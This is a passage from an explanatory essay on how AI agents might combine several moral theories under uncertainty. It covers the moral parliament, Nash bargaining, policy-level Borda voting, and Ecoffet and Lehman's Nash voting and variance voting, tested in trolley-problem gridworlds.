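After 5,000 steps, the chance of at least one win is over 99%. If the action is irreversible and available throughout, one win is enough. The objection applies to any lottery that gives every theory a chance in proportion to its credence.

The agent could instead draw a theory once, before deployment, and follow it from then on. This reduces the risk to 0.1% for one agent. But Ecoffet and Lehman point out that many teams may deploy agents, each with its own draw, and a thousand such draws bring the risk back to 63%. The agent would also need a new draw each time a designer revises the credences.

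### The moral parliament

In *Moral uncertainty*, a 2009 blog post, Bostrom proposed choosing between options through an imaginary parliament in which each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain and then vote. They act as if the winner will be drawn by lottery, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, but the parliament always takes the option with the most votes. In Bostrom's example, a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total happiness, might live selfishly in most respects but donate part of their income to research on existential risks.

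Newberry and Ord developed the idea and called the voting rule proportional-chances voting. Delegates can trade votes across motions and introduce compromise options. Because delegates expect a lottery, even a majority has a reason to negotiate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with the case of Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to supporting homeless people. The two decisions are independent, and two theories score the combinations as follows.

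| Combination | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support the homeless | −10 | 10 |

Suppose that Jenny has 60% credence in utilitarianism. If delegates vote on each decision separately by majority, the utilitarians win both and score 10, so they have no reason to accept the second combination, which scores 9. If the delegates instead expect a lottery on each decision, the utilitarians' expected score is only 2 and the other side's is −2. Both sides then do better if the utilitarians vote to let two die in return for the other delegates' votes to reduce extinction risk. All the delegates vote for the same combination, so a lottery would not change the outcome.

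Trading therefore restores some sensitivity to stakes, because each theory's delegates give up the decision that matters less under their theory. They don't need to know how their units compare with the other side's. In Kira's case, Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on lentil curry, because none of them objects to it strongly, whereas the Borda count selected the linguine. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that this is a judgement and that the example lacks the structure needed for a formal verdict.

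An agent that holds a new vote at every time step cannot make such trades. A trade might let AvoidWolf's preferred action win now in return for FindFood's winning later, but an ordinary Q-function does not represent that agreement, so it would not affect later votes. The state would have to include a record of the concessions owed, and the arbitrator would have to enforce them. A simpler substitute is to give each theory a budget of votes to use over many steps.

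Newberry and Ord see a related dilemma. If the parliament takes narrow decisions one at a time, it can choose a sequence that is worse than another according to every theory. If it considers all of an agent's possible decisions together, it avoids this problem, but the decision becomes too complex to work out. They recommend convening the parliament when the moral stakes are significant and the options reasonably clear. This advice is reasonable for a person, but an agent's designer would still need a rule for recognising such occasions.

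Majority preferences can also form a cycle. If one theory ranks three options in the order A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B, then two of the three theories rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. When only two options are available, the theories have nothing to trade, so the parliament's choices between different pairs can conflict. Newberry and Ord call this a major defect but suspect that it is almost unavoidable. They cite an argument by Nick Beckstead that any approach to uncertainty must have inconsistent preferences of this kind, let tiny probabilities of enormous stakes dominate its decisions, or be excessively timid about such stakes.

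Another problem is that the hidden plurality rule relies on the delegates never discovering the deception. Newberry and Ord reply that we can stipulate this because the delegates are imaginary, but delegates that learn from experience would discover it. A designer could train them with real lotteries and switch to plurality at deployment. The Q-functions would then predict the results of a policy that the agent no longer follows.

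Proportional chances also give fringe theories some leverage. In Ecoffet and Lehman's example, a theory with 60% credence scores one action at 100 and the internet shutdown at −10,000. A 0.1% chance of the shutdown lowers its expected score by about 10 points, so its delegates would give up almost that much to persuade the fringe delegates to vote for something else. Newberry and Ord count this willingness to bargain with small minorities as an advantage. The same willingness also rewards strategic exaggeration, since delegates could threaten to vote for an option that they do not want but others dread.

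Newberry and Ord argue that the parliament can find compromises that no weighted sum would choose. Suppose one action scores 1 for the first theory and 0 for the second, another has the opposite scores, and a third scores 0.4 for both. Whatever the weights, one of the first two actions has a higher weighted sum than the third. But delegates who expect a lottery would reject the third action too. If both theories have the same number of delegates, each side can expect 0.5 from the lottery, and if not, the larger side can expect more. The parliament would choose the compromise only if its delegates were averse to risk.

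### Bargaining with a formula

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the imagined negotiation with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for how people might divide the gains from cooperating. Applied to Q-values, it chooses the action, or the lottery over actions, with the largest value of

Π ( Q_i(s,a) − d_i )^C_i,

where Π means that the terms for all the theories are multiplied together. The number d_i is the disagreement point, which is what theory i would get if the negotiations failed. Each theory's gain over this point is raised to the power of its credence. Multiplying one theory's rewards by ten multiplies the product by the same amount for every option, so the choice stays the same.

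Moral theories do not negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several options for this disagreement point, including the worst available result for each theory, the result of random dictatorship, and doing nothing.

Suppose that each theory's disagreement point is its worst result. With two actions and two opposed theories, the formula gives the same lottery as random dictatorship. If the theories have credences of 0.6 and 0.4, it picks their favoured actions 60% and 40% of the time, even if the actions' scores differ by 1 under one theory and by 1,000 under the other. When the two theories score three actions 0, 99, 100 and 100, 99, 0, the formula picks the middle action at any credence between 1% and 99%. An agent that rescaled each theory's scores to run from 0 to 1, then added them with credence weights, would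 pick the middle action over the same range, so bargaining does little more in this example than put the scores on a common scale.

In Jenny's case, the formula's answer depends on how much she includes in the decision, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a serious weakness. With equal credences, she should toss a coin for each of her two decisions if she treats them separately, but let two people die and reduce extinction risk if she treats them as one. The second answer holds for any credence between 5% and 95% when the worst undominated result is each theory's disagreement point. Any limit on what she includes seems arbitrary unless she includes everything she will ever decide. Adding up scores on a fixed common scale avoids this problem when the decisions are independent.

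Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also question the kind of compromise the formula favours. Suppose a donor is equally unsure whether to fund poverty relief or animal welfare, and each theory's score rises in proportion to the money its cause receives. Giving half to each ranks highest under the formula, but so does tossing a coin for the whole sum. People who want to split their donations would probably like the coin toss less. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. They think the best argument for bargaining is that it is harder for improbable theories with enormous stakes to dominate, although an unfavourable disagreement point can weaken this advantage.

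### Voting on whole policies

Ranking votes can respond to stakes if each option covers several decisions. In Jenny's case, with 60% credence in utilitarianism, a Borda count over the four combinations gives the compromise 1 point and utilitarianism's top choice 0.6. The compromise wins as long as neither theory has more than two-thirds of the credence. But strategic misreporting can change the result. If the ranking reported for utilitarianism falsely puts the compromise third, below the option of killing one and supporting the homeless, the compromise falls to −0.2 and utilitarianism's top choice wins. An arbitrator that reads the rankings directly from the Q-functions would prevent this.

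*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) applies the same idea to complete policies. Several people have different reward functions for the same Markov decision process, and each ranks every policy by its expected reward. Listing the policies is usually impossible because their number grows exponentially with the number of states, so the paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. All the possible descriptions form a geometric shape, and a policy's Borda score for one person is the fraction of the shape's volume that this person ranks below it. Volume is the kind of measure that MacAskill's version of Borda needs, but it still changes if a designer splits one action into two.

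Alamdari and colleagues tested the method on five warehouses, each of which could be normal, risky or having an incident. The agent could inspect at most one warehouse at a time. The people cared about different warehouses and used different reward scales. With five people who each cared about one warehouse, Borda gave a Gini index of 0.02, where 0 means that everyone does equally well. Maximising the sum of rewards gave an index of 0.44 and almost ignored one person. Plurality was optimal for one person and ignored nearly everyone else. They rescaled each person's results to run from 0 to 1 before measuring inequality, which favours rules that ignore reward scales.

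Finding the plurality winner among policies is provably computationally hard, even approximately. It is not known how hard it is to find the Borda winner, but standard optimisation software has been used to compute approximate winners. The method needs a model of the environment, whereas an agent that votes on Q-values can learn them from experience.

No learning agent yet seems to have Q-functions that bargain as delegates in a moral parliament. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark of moral dilemmas for reinforcement learning agents, tests a random policy, ordinary reinforcement learning, a method that subtracts moral costs from rewards, and two methods that limit those costs. None of these uses voting. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) gives one agent several moral theories, but it orders them by priority, with ties allowed, and compares plans using a formal system of argumentation.

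## Nash voting, where moral theories spend a vote budget

Ecoffet and Lehman built an arbitrator that gives each moral theory a limited budget of votes, so a theory can concede a minor decision and save its votes for a later one without negotiating. They call it Nash voting because each theory casts the votes that serve it best given how the others vote, as in a Nash equilibrium.

Nash voting rests on a more exact version of the principle of Proportional Say. In this version, a theory's credence is its share of supporters in an imagined electorate, and every elector has the same number of votes to spend. In practice, all the theories get equal budgets and pay the same prices for votes, and the arbitrator multiplies each theory's votes by its credence.

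### How a vote works

Each theory has a voter, a neural network that learns how to spend the theory's votes. All voters receive equal budgets at the start of an episode, which is one complete run of the task. Each time step then goes as follows.

1. Voter i gives every action a number V_i(s,a), which is positive for a vote in favour and negative for a vote against.
2. The arbitrator subtracts the cost of these votes from the voter's budget. In the main version, the cost is the sum of the votes' absolute values. If a voter overspends, the arbitrator shrinks its votes until they cost exactly what it has left, and it has no votes for the rest of the episode.
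3. The agent takes the action with the largest Σ C_i V_i(s,a).

In a talk about the method, Ecoffet and Lehman worked through one such step for an agent deciding whether to divert a trolley.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| Budget before | 3.5 | 2.1 | |
| Vote on doing nothing | 1 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Vote on switching | −2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Cost | 3 | 1.5 | |
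| Budget after | 0.5 | 0.6 | |

Theory 1 spends twice as much as theory 2, but theory 2 has four times the credence, so the agent throws the switch. If theory 1 had only 1.5 left in its budget, the arbitrator would halve its votes to 0.5 and −1.

The voters learn as competitors, each voting to maximize only its own theory's total reward. Multiplying a theory's rewards by ten does not change its best votes or its vote budget, so Nash voting, unlike the auctions of Shabadi and Mallik, is scale-invariant, at least in equilibrium.

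### The price of a vote

Nash voting with absolute costs resembles cumulative voting, in which people distribute a fixed number of votes as they like. With squared costs, it resembles quadratic voting, in which one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Neither cumulative nor quadratic voting normally allows votes against an option.

Economists who design voting systems generally prefer quadratic costs. If every extra vote has the same small chance of changing a result, a voter facing absolute costs should spend its whole budget on the decision where it has most at stake. Under quadratic costs, each extra vote uses more of the budget than the last, so the voter does best to cast votes in proportion to the stakes, and its votes show how much each decision matters to it. This reasoning fits a large electorate better than two voters that have learned to predict each other, because between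 those two an extra vote either changes the result or does nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman found that absolute costs gave much more stable results, and used them in their main experiments.

With quadratic costs, it also matters whether credence scales the votes or the budgets. Suppose utilitarianism has a credence of 0.6 and deontology 0.4, the agent faces a single trolley problem, and the theories can vote only in favour of an action. If credence scaled the budgets, utilitarianism could cast √0.6 ≈ 0.77 votes for switching and deontology √0.4 ≈ 0.63 for doing nothing, so the agent would switch.

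Now suppose the designer divides deontology into two forms, each with a credence of 0.2. Both forms still favour doing nothing. Each can cast √0.2 ≈ 0.45 votes, for a total of 0.89, so the agent does nothing. The outcome has changed even though the total credence in deontology is still 0.4. If that credence were divided equally among ten forms, they would have 2 votes in total.

If credence scales the votes instead, each theory casts 1 vote, and the votes are weighted 0.6 and 0.4. Splitting deontology replaces the 0.4 with 0.2 + 0.2, which makes no difference as long as both forms have the same preferences. Ecoffet and Lehman chose this method because most ethical theories have countless variants, and philosophers may always discover that one theory is really two. With absolute costs, scaling the votes and scaling the budget give the same result, since a theory with half the budget can cast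 half the votes.

### The trolley grids

Ecoffet and Lehman ran their experiments in four versions of their trolley world. In all of them, the agent can divert the trolley onto a side track by standing on the switch when the trolley reaches a fork. The four versions are:

- *Classic*: one bystander is on the side track.
- *Double*: two people are on the side track, and the agent can instead stop the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it.
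- *Guard*: the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the man.
- *Doomsday*: the agent can also set off an event that harms a great many people.

The agent moves up, down, left or right, so the theories vote on moves rather than directly on outcomes. Each voter receives the grid layout, the number X, the credences and its remaining budget. It learns by proximal policy optimisation, which Shabadi and Mallik also used for their auctions. There is no discounting.

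Training lasted 10 million steps, with X drawn at random in each episode from the real numbers between 1 and 10. The voters also trained under many different credences, so a designer can change the credences later without retraining them. This would make it easier to build the kind of agent Szabo and Modgil want, which adjusts its credences while it runs. However, if the credences changed mid-episode, the voters would already have spent part of their budgets based on the old ones.

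Ecoffet and Lehman ran the trained agent once for each of 90,000 combinations of X and credence and mapped what it did. They made 20 maps, one every 500,000 steps, and normally published the last. Where the maps kept changing, they published the one they thought best represented the equilibrium. They trained each variant only once, with settings chosen somewhat arbitrarily and not tuned much. The maps are therefore good illustrations of what Nash voting can do, but they are little evidence of how reliably it does so.

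### Insensitivity to stakes in a single decision

In the classic problem, utilitarianism has X − 1 at stake and deontology has 1, the penalty for harming the bystander. When X is close to 1, the two options are almost equal under utilitarianism, so one would expect deontology to prevail even at low credence. When X is large, one would expect a modest credence in utilitarianism to be enough for the agent to switch.

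Under Nash voting, each voter should spend its whole budget on the action it prefers, however slight the preference, because votes are worthless once the episode ends. The credence-weighted votes are then C for switching and 1 − C for doing nothing, where C is the credence in utilitarianism. The agent switches if C is above 0.5, whether X is 1.1 or 10, and the trained agent did this. With the credence-weighted sum of rewards, by contrast, the threshold falls from 0.2 with five people on the track to 0.1 with ten.

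Economists have studied the same problem in committees. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) considers two voters choosing between two options. Each voter gains either 1 or 2 from getting their way, and only that voter knows which. If they disagree, a voter who gains 2 should win over one who gains 1, but a voter who gains 1 will always claim to gain 2.

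With only two voters, a more complex rule may add little. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, studied rules that treat all voters alike, which corresponds to theories with equal credence. They prove that for two voters and two options, a majority rule that ignores how strongly voters prefer an option always gives the highest expected welfare. With three or more voters, some rules that account for this intensity do better in certain cases. This result does not apply to an arbitrator that can look up each theory's Q-values, because such an arbitrator does not have to rely on what the voters report.

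Insensitivity to stakes also has the advantage that an improbable theory cannot take over a decision just because it assigns enormous stakes to it. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, give the example of a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right-hand room. Four people live in the left-hand room, but there is only a 50% chance they are at home.

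| | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 |

The credence-weighted totals are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so a robot that adds up the scores goes right, as the theory with 1% credence recommends. Under Nash voting it would go left.

Szabo and colleagues assume that the theories share a scale and propose, among other things, that the robot rank actions by their credence-weighted median score. With two theories, this median is the score given by the theory with more credence, so in a single decision the rule makes the same choice as Nash voting. Like Nash voting, it has the drawback that a theory with 51% credence always determines the choice, even when the choice matters very little according to that theory and a great deal according to the other.

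### Saving votes for a later decision

Votes can show how strongly voters care about each decision if the same budget has to cover several decisions. Jackson and Sonnenschein suggest letting each voter claim a high stake in only one of two decisions. Voters then have to indicate which decision they care about more, and they have no reason to lie about that.

Ecoffet and Lehman tested a version of this idea in episodes made up of two classic trolley problems in a row. Each voter had a single budget for both problems and learned the second X only after the first problem was over. The second X is 5.5 on average, which gives utilitarianism an average stake of 4.5. If the first X is only 2, its stake there is 1, so the utilitarian voter does better to save its votes for the second problem. The trained agent became somewhat sensitive to stakes in the first problem, but the boundary between switching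 and doing nothing was ragged because training was unstable.

Casella (2005), in *Storable votes*, had already worked out the best strategy for a similar game. Two committee members make two yes-or-no decisions. Each member receives one vote per decision and can save the first vote for the second decision, when they use all the votes they have left. On the first decision, a member should vote only if it matters to them at least as much as an average one. If importance is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and there is no discounting, the threshold is 0.5.

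With these numbers, Casella's formulas give each member an expected total gain of 0.28 over the two meetings, compared with 0.25 when votes cannot be saved. Always choosing the option with the larger combined gain would give 0.33, so saving votes achieves a little over a third of the possible improvement. One reason the improvement isn't larger is that members still cast all their remaining votes at the last meeting, whatever the stakes. The same happens at the last decision in an episode of Nash voting.

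More decisions should help further. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that if a scheme rations each voter's claims, the loss from dishonesty becomes negligible as the number of linked decisions grows. For example, if gains of 1 and 2 are equally likely, a voter has to claim 2 in half of the decisions. Voters then do best by being as truthful as the ration allows. The proof does not require money or comparing different voters' units, so it is well suited to moral theories. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected one of the definitions but confirmed the theorem.

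The theorem applies to independent copies of one decision, with known odds for how much each voter will care. A reinforcement learning agent's decisions are rarely independent, because each action affects which states come next. Nash voting also lets voters spend their votes as they like, whereas Jackson and Sonnenschein fix how often a voter may make each claim. Their result gives reason to expect votes to be more informative in longer episodes, but doesn't guarantee it.

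The designer also partly decides how long an episode lasts. A household robot that runs for years has no natural point at which to refill the budgets. Hourly refills would encourage the voters to spend freely on trivial matters, while yearly refills would require them to predict a whole year of decisions.

### Why the compromise loses

The double trolley problem gives the agent three options, which score as follows.

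| | Push the man | Switch (hits 2) | Do nothing (hits X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Altered deontology | −1 | −4 | 0 |

Altered deontology is not meant as a serious theory and appears only in a later experiment. Utilitarianism favours pushing the man whenever X is above 1, while deontology favours doing nothing and ranks pushing below diverting the trolley. Diverting the trolley is therefore the natural compromise. With five people on the track, adding the credence-weighted scores would select it at any credence in utilitarianism between 0.25 and 0.75. Variance voting, which rescales each theory's Q-values before adding them, also selects it when the credences are similar.

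Under Nash voting, the trained agent pushed the man if utilitarianism had more credence and did nothing if deontology had more. Apart from minor artefacts, it never switched. Treating the episode as a single vote shows why. Suppose utilitarianism has a credence of 0.55 and puts all its votes on pushing. With absolute costs, deontology can change the gap between pushing and any other action by at most 0.45, whether it votes against pushing, for switching or for both. Pushing wins whatever deontology does, so the utilitarian voter has no reason to compromise.

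Ecoffet and Lehman attribute part of the problem to how much information each voter has about its opponent. To test this, they randomly assigned each of the two voters a role in every training episode, either utilitarian, deontologist or altered deontologist, and told it only its own role. When a utilitarian then faced a deontologist, the agent occasionally switched.

This ignorance should not matter in a single vote, because the theory with more credence can win without knowing anything about its opponent. But the agent makes several moves in each episode, and the voters have to divide their budgets among them. A voter that can predict when its opponent will spend can outbid it at those moments, so not knowing the opponent could plausibly allow some compromises. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from one unstable training run and a map that Ecoffet and Lehman picked by eye.

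Quadratic costs also produced some compromises when the credences were nearly equal. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that these were artefacts, because training was very unstable and the same cost rule led the agent to lie pointlessly in the guard problem. But the cost rule itself may also favour compromise, because a voter can create a larger gap between two actions by voting for one and against the other. With a budget of 1, a voter that wants to stop the push can vote −0.71 on pushing and 0.71 on switching, for a gap of 1.41. A voter that wants to protect the push has to beat both alternatives. Its best vote is 0.82 on pushing and −0.41 on each of the others, for a gap of 1.22. In a single vote, this voter is therefore certain to win only if its credence is above about 0.54. Between 0.5 and 0.54, the weaker theory has some chance of getting the agent to switch.

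Compromise can also occur when there are more than two theories. Suppose theory A has a credence of 0.4, and theories B and C have 0.3 each. B and C have different favourites, but both rank the same action second and A's favourite last. If B and C put all their votes on this shared second choice, it beats A's favourite by 0.6 to 0.4. Neither B nor C can do better by changing its votes alone, so this is an equilibrium in which the agent takes an action that no theory ranks first. But if B and C each vote for their own favourites, A's favourite wins, and the procedure doesn't ensure that B and C learn to cooperate.

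### Tactical voting and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

B and C vote tactically in this example, because their votes do not match what they most want. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Gibbard (1973) and Satterthwaite (1975) proved independently, limits how far voting rules can prevent this. It covers rules that pick a single winner from the voters' rankings without using chance. *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (Endriss, 2024) gives a standard statement of it. If there are at least three options, each of them can win, and no voter can ever gain by submitting a false ranking, then the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular voter always decides the result.

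The theorem does not apply directly to Nash voting, because voters submit numbers instead of rankings. But Gibbard also proved a broader version that covers anything voters might submit, so it applies to Nash voting too. It shows that any rule with three or more possible outcomes and no dictator must sometimes make a voter's best choice depend on what the others do. In a single vote between two theories, with absolute costs, the theory with more credence is in effect a dictator and does not need tactics. With three theories and no majority, as in the example of A, B and C, a theory's best vote depends on how the others vote.

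The theorem does not explain all the problems with Nash voting, which ignores the stakes even in votes between two options, where the theorem does not apply. The theorem also does not show that tactical voting will be common or do much harm. For example, Jackson and Sonnenschein's scheme comes close to honesty over many decisions because it requires truthfulness to benefit the voter only on average, given known odds, and not in every conceivable case. A lottery such as random dictatorship also falls outside the theorem, although it has other faults.

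The theorem also assumes that voters can choose what they submit. People's preferences are hard to observe, but an agent's designer can read a theory's preferences from its Q-function and have the arbitrator calculate the votes from them. Ecoffet and Lehman did this in variance voting.

### Unstable training

The voters often failed to settle on a strategy. Ecoffet and Lehman saw the maps keep changing in the guard problem, the pair of classic problems and the experiment with unknown opponents. When they ran two double trolley problems in a row, training was completely unstable, and they could not tell whether a stable equilibrium existed.

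A small example shows why there may be no equilibrium, at least without randomised votes. Suppose utilitarianism has a credence of 0.6 and deontology 0.4. They disagree about two decisions that matter equally to both, and each theory has a single vote budget to divide between the decisions. After weighting by credence, the budgets are 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology.

- If utilitarianism spends 0.3 on each decision, deontology can spend 0.4 on one of them and win it.
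- If utilitarianism can predict which one, it can spend 0.5 there and 0.1 on the other, and win both.
- Deontology then does better to move its votes to the other decision, and utilitarianism has to adjust again.

This cycle continues as long as the stronger theory has less than two-thirds of the credence. Above that, it can outspend its rival on both decisions at once.

The way out of such a cycle is to choose at random between quite different plans. Ecoffet and Lehman's voters could not really do this. During training, their votes varied at random around an average, which only poorly approximates switching between spending 0.4 and spending nothing. For the maps, each voter always cast its average vote. Better training might therefore not remove the instability, and randomised votes would not suit a designer who wants predictable behaviour.

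### Draining a rival's budget

Ecoffet and Lehman raise another worry that they did not investigate. A theory might steer the agent into situations where the stakes are high for rival theories, so that those theories use up their votes and lose later decisions.

For example, with the same credences, suppose the theories disagree about only one decision, which is worth 1 to each. Utilitarianism wins it by 0.6 to 0.4. Now suppose deontology can first lead the agent to a place where another action is available, worth −100 to utilitarianism and 0 to deontology. To be sure of blocking this action, utilitarianism has to spend slightly more than 0.4 against it, which leaves it with less than 0.2. Deontology can save all its votes and win the original decision. Utilitarianism could save its votes instead, but the risk is worth taking only if there is at least a 99% chance that deontology will not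 vote for the harmful action.

Nobody seems to have tested whether learned voters discover this tactic, or to have used Nash voting outside the trolley grids. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that methods for encouraging cooperation between separate learning agents might help.

The closest evidence comes from committees. In *Agenda control as a cheap talk game*, Casella (2011) studied committees whose members each have one ordinary vote on every proposal and a single bonus vote to use on any of them. The chair, who is also a member, decides the order of the proposals and might put other members' priorities first so that they use up their bonus votes.

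In theory, the chair gains very little from choosing the order of the proposals. When the order reveals nothing about the chair's priorities, every member can use the bonus vote on the proposal that matters most to them, wherever it comes on the agenda. In other equilibria, the order reveals something about the chair's plans, which helps the chair slightly because the others avoid competing on the same proposals. Participants in laboratory experiments had trouble working out these subtler strategies, but they still earned almost exactly what the theory predicted because they mostly put the bonus vote on their top priority.

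Columbia University's web page *Storable votes*, on the same family of voting methods, also reports that laboratory groups came remarkably close to the efficiency of the equilibrium, although the equilibrium is hard to calculate. Voting with a budget therefore seems to tolerate mistakes fairly well, at least when the voters are people and the decisions are separate. But Casella's chair could only reorder a fixed list of proposals, while a theory that helps steer an agent can also affect which decisions come up and how much rival theories stand to lose in them.

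## Variance voting, which rescales each theory's values before adding them

Under Nash voting, the agent ignored stakes and rarely compromised because a theory could use its whole voting budget on an action it only slightly preferred. In variance voting, the arbitrator calculates each theory's votes from its Q-function instead of letting the theory choose them, so the votes always reflect how strong the theory's preferences are. Ecoffet and Lehman adapted the idea from philosophical work on comparing moral theories, which had considered only single decisions.

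### The formula

Raw Q-values depend on each theory's units, so the arbitrator first divides them by a measure of how widely they usually spread. Suppose there are k actions. In state s, theory i's mean Q-value is

μ_i(s) = (1/k) Σ_a Q_i(s,a)

and its variance, averaged over states, is

σ_i² = E_s [ (1/k) Σ_a ( Q_i(s,a) − μ_i(s) )² ],

where E_s is the average over the states that the agent visits under its current policy. The agent takes the action with the largest

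Σ_i C_i ( Q_i(s,a) − μ_i(s) ) / √(σ_i² + ε).

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero when a theory's Q-values are the same for all actions in every state. Multiplying a theory's rewards by ten multiplies both its Q-values and σ_i by ten, so its votes stay the same. Subtracting the mean shifts every action's total by the same amount, so it never changes the winner.

The learning algorithm, Variance-Sarsa, gives each theory two neural networks, one for its Q-values and one for σ_i². Each step goes as follows.

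1. The agent takes the action with the largest total vote, or occasionally a random one. The chance of a random action starts at 10% and falls to zero.
2. Each Q-network moves towards r_i + γ Q_i(s′,a′), where a′ is the agent's actual next action. This Sarsa target avoids the illusion of control.
3. Each variance network moves towards the variance of its theory's Q-values in the current state.

The variance network receives the credences as input but not the state, so it learns the average variance over all the states the agent visits. The credences are included because they affect what the agent does, and therefore which states it visits.

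### From vote budgets to variances

Ecoffet and Lehman derive the formula from Nash voting with quadratic costs. They require each theory's votes to be a rescaled copy of its Q-values:

V_i(s,a) = ( Q_i(s,a) − β_i(s) ) / α_i

The theory's only free parameters are the shift β_i(s) and the scale α_i. Its votes in each state use Σ_a V_i(s,a)² of a total budget of nk, where n is the number of steps in an episode. The derivation also assumes that the sequence of states is fixed, so votes do not affect which decisions come up later.

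The shift has no effect on which action wins, so the theory should choose the one that makes its votes cheapest, which is the mean μ_i(s). A smaller α_i means larger votes, so the theory should lower α_i until it has spent the whole budget:

Σ_s Σ_a ( Q_i(s,a) − μ_i(s) )² / α_i² = nk

Solving for α_i² gives the variance averaged over the n states, which is σ_i².

Suppose an episode consists of two classic trolley problems, with two people on the track in the first and ten in the second. Under utilitarianism, doing nothing scores −2 in the first problem and −10 in the second, and switching scores −1 in both. The utilitarian Q-values therefore lie 0.5 on either side of their mean in the first problem and 4.5 on either side in the second. The average variance is (0.25 + 20.25)/2 = 10.25, so σ is 3.20 and the votes are ±0.16 and ±1.41. About 1% of utilitarianism's budget goes to the first problem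 and 99% to the second. Deontology's Q-values are equally far apart in both problems, so its votes are ±1 each time. With equal credences, the agent does nothing in the first problem and switches in the second.

A fixed sequence is a strong assumption, since an agent's actions normally affect what it faces next. The derivation therefore explains why the formula is natural, but it does not show that a theory free to choose its own scale would choose the one the formula gives in a real task.

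### Where the sensitivity to stakes comes from

The variance must be averaged over states because, if the arbitrator calculated it separately for each two-action decision, each theory would always vote +1 for one action and −1 for the other. In the classic trolley problem, for example, the utilitarian Q-values lie (X − 1)/2 above and below their mean, and their standard deviation is also (X − 1)/2. The stakes would then have no effect, and the theory with more credence would always win, as in Nash voting.

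If we simplify the grid to its one real decision, with X spread evenly from 1 to 10 as in training, the average utilitarian variance is 6.75, so the standard deviation is about 2.60. The deontological standard deviation is 0.5. With credence C in utilitarianism, the agent switches when

C (X − 1)/5.20 > 1 − C.

This requires a credence above 0.84 when X is 2, but only 0.37 when X is 10. A plain credence-weighted sum gives the same condition if the deontological penalty for switching is 5.20. Under variance voting, the condition stays the same whether the designer sets the penalty at 1 or 10.

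Ecoffet and Lehman's experimental results match this. In a single classic trolley problem, the trained agent switched at lower credences in utilitarianism as X rose. Multiplying the deontological penalty by ten did not change the result.

The thresholds depend on the range of problems the agent meets. If X varied between 1 and 100 instead, the utilitarian standard deviation would be about 28.6, and switching at X = 10 would require a credence of 0.86 rather than 0.37. Both theories still assign the same values to that decision, but ten people is now a small number compared with those in the agent's usual decisions. Two agents with the same theories and credences can therefore treat the same dilemma differently because they usually meet different problems.

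### Choosing the compromise

In the double trolley problem with X = 5, the two theories' scores have the same variance, 2.89, so we divide both sets of scores by its square root, 1.70. With equal credences, the votes are as follows.

| | Push the man | Switch (hits 2) | Do nothing (hits 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Deontological score | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Utilitarian vote | 0.98 | 0.39 | −1.37 |
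| Deontological vote | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Weighted total | −0.20 | 0.39 | −0.20 |

Switching wins although neither theory ranks it first, because each theory's favourite is the other's worst option.

Averaging over X from 1 to 10 raises the utilitarian standard deviation to 2.29. At X = 5, switching then wins for any credence in utilitarianism between 0.31 and 0.80. The lower limit is 0.14 at X = 10 and 0.57 at X = 3. This matches the behavior of the trained agent, which switched when the credences were fairly similar, and over a wider range as the stakes rose.

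### The philosophical case for equal variance

Cotton-Barratt gave a geometric argument for equalising variance in *Geometric reasons for normalising variance to aggregate preferences* (2013). MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord developed the case in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020). They start from a principle of equal say, which holds that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions.

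The geometric argument treats each theory as a point in space, with one coordinate for each option's score. With two options, a theory that scores them −4 and 1 lies at (−4, 1). Theories that score both options equally lie on a diagonal line and do not affect the choice. A theory's distance from that line is a natural measure of its influence. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores, so rescaling every theory to the same distance gives them all the same variance.

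The result depends on how one measures distance. Adding up the differences along each coordinate leads to equal average deviations from the median, while taking only the largest difference leads to equal ranges. MacAskill and colleagues prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but they accept that it is not obviously correct. *Geometry on the Utility Space* (2015) offers some support by proving that only one Riemannian (smooth) metric, that of a round sphere, respects the symmetries of the space of utilities. However, the two rival measures are not Riemannian, so the proof does not rule them out.

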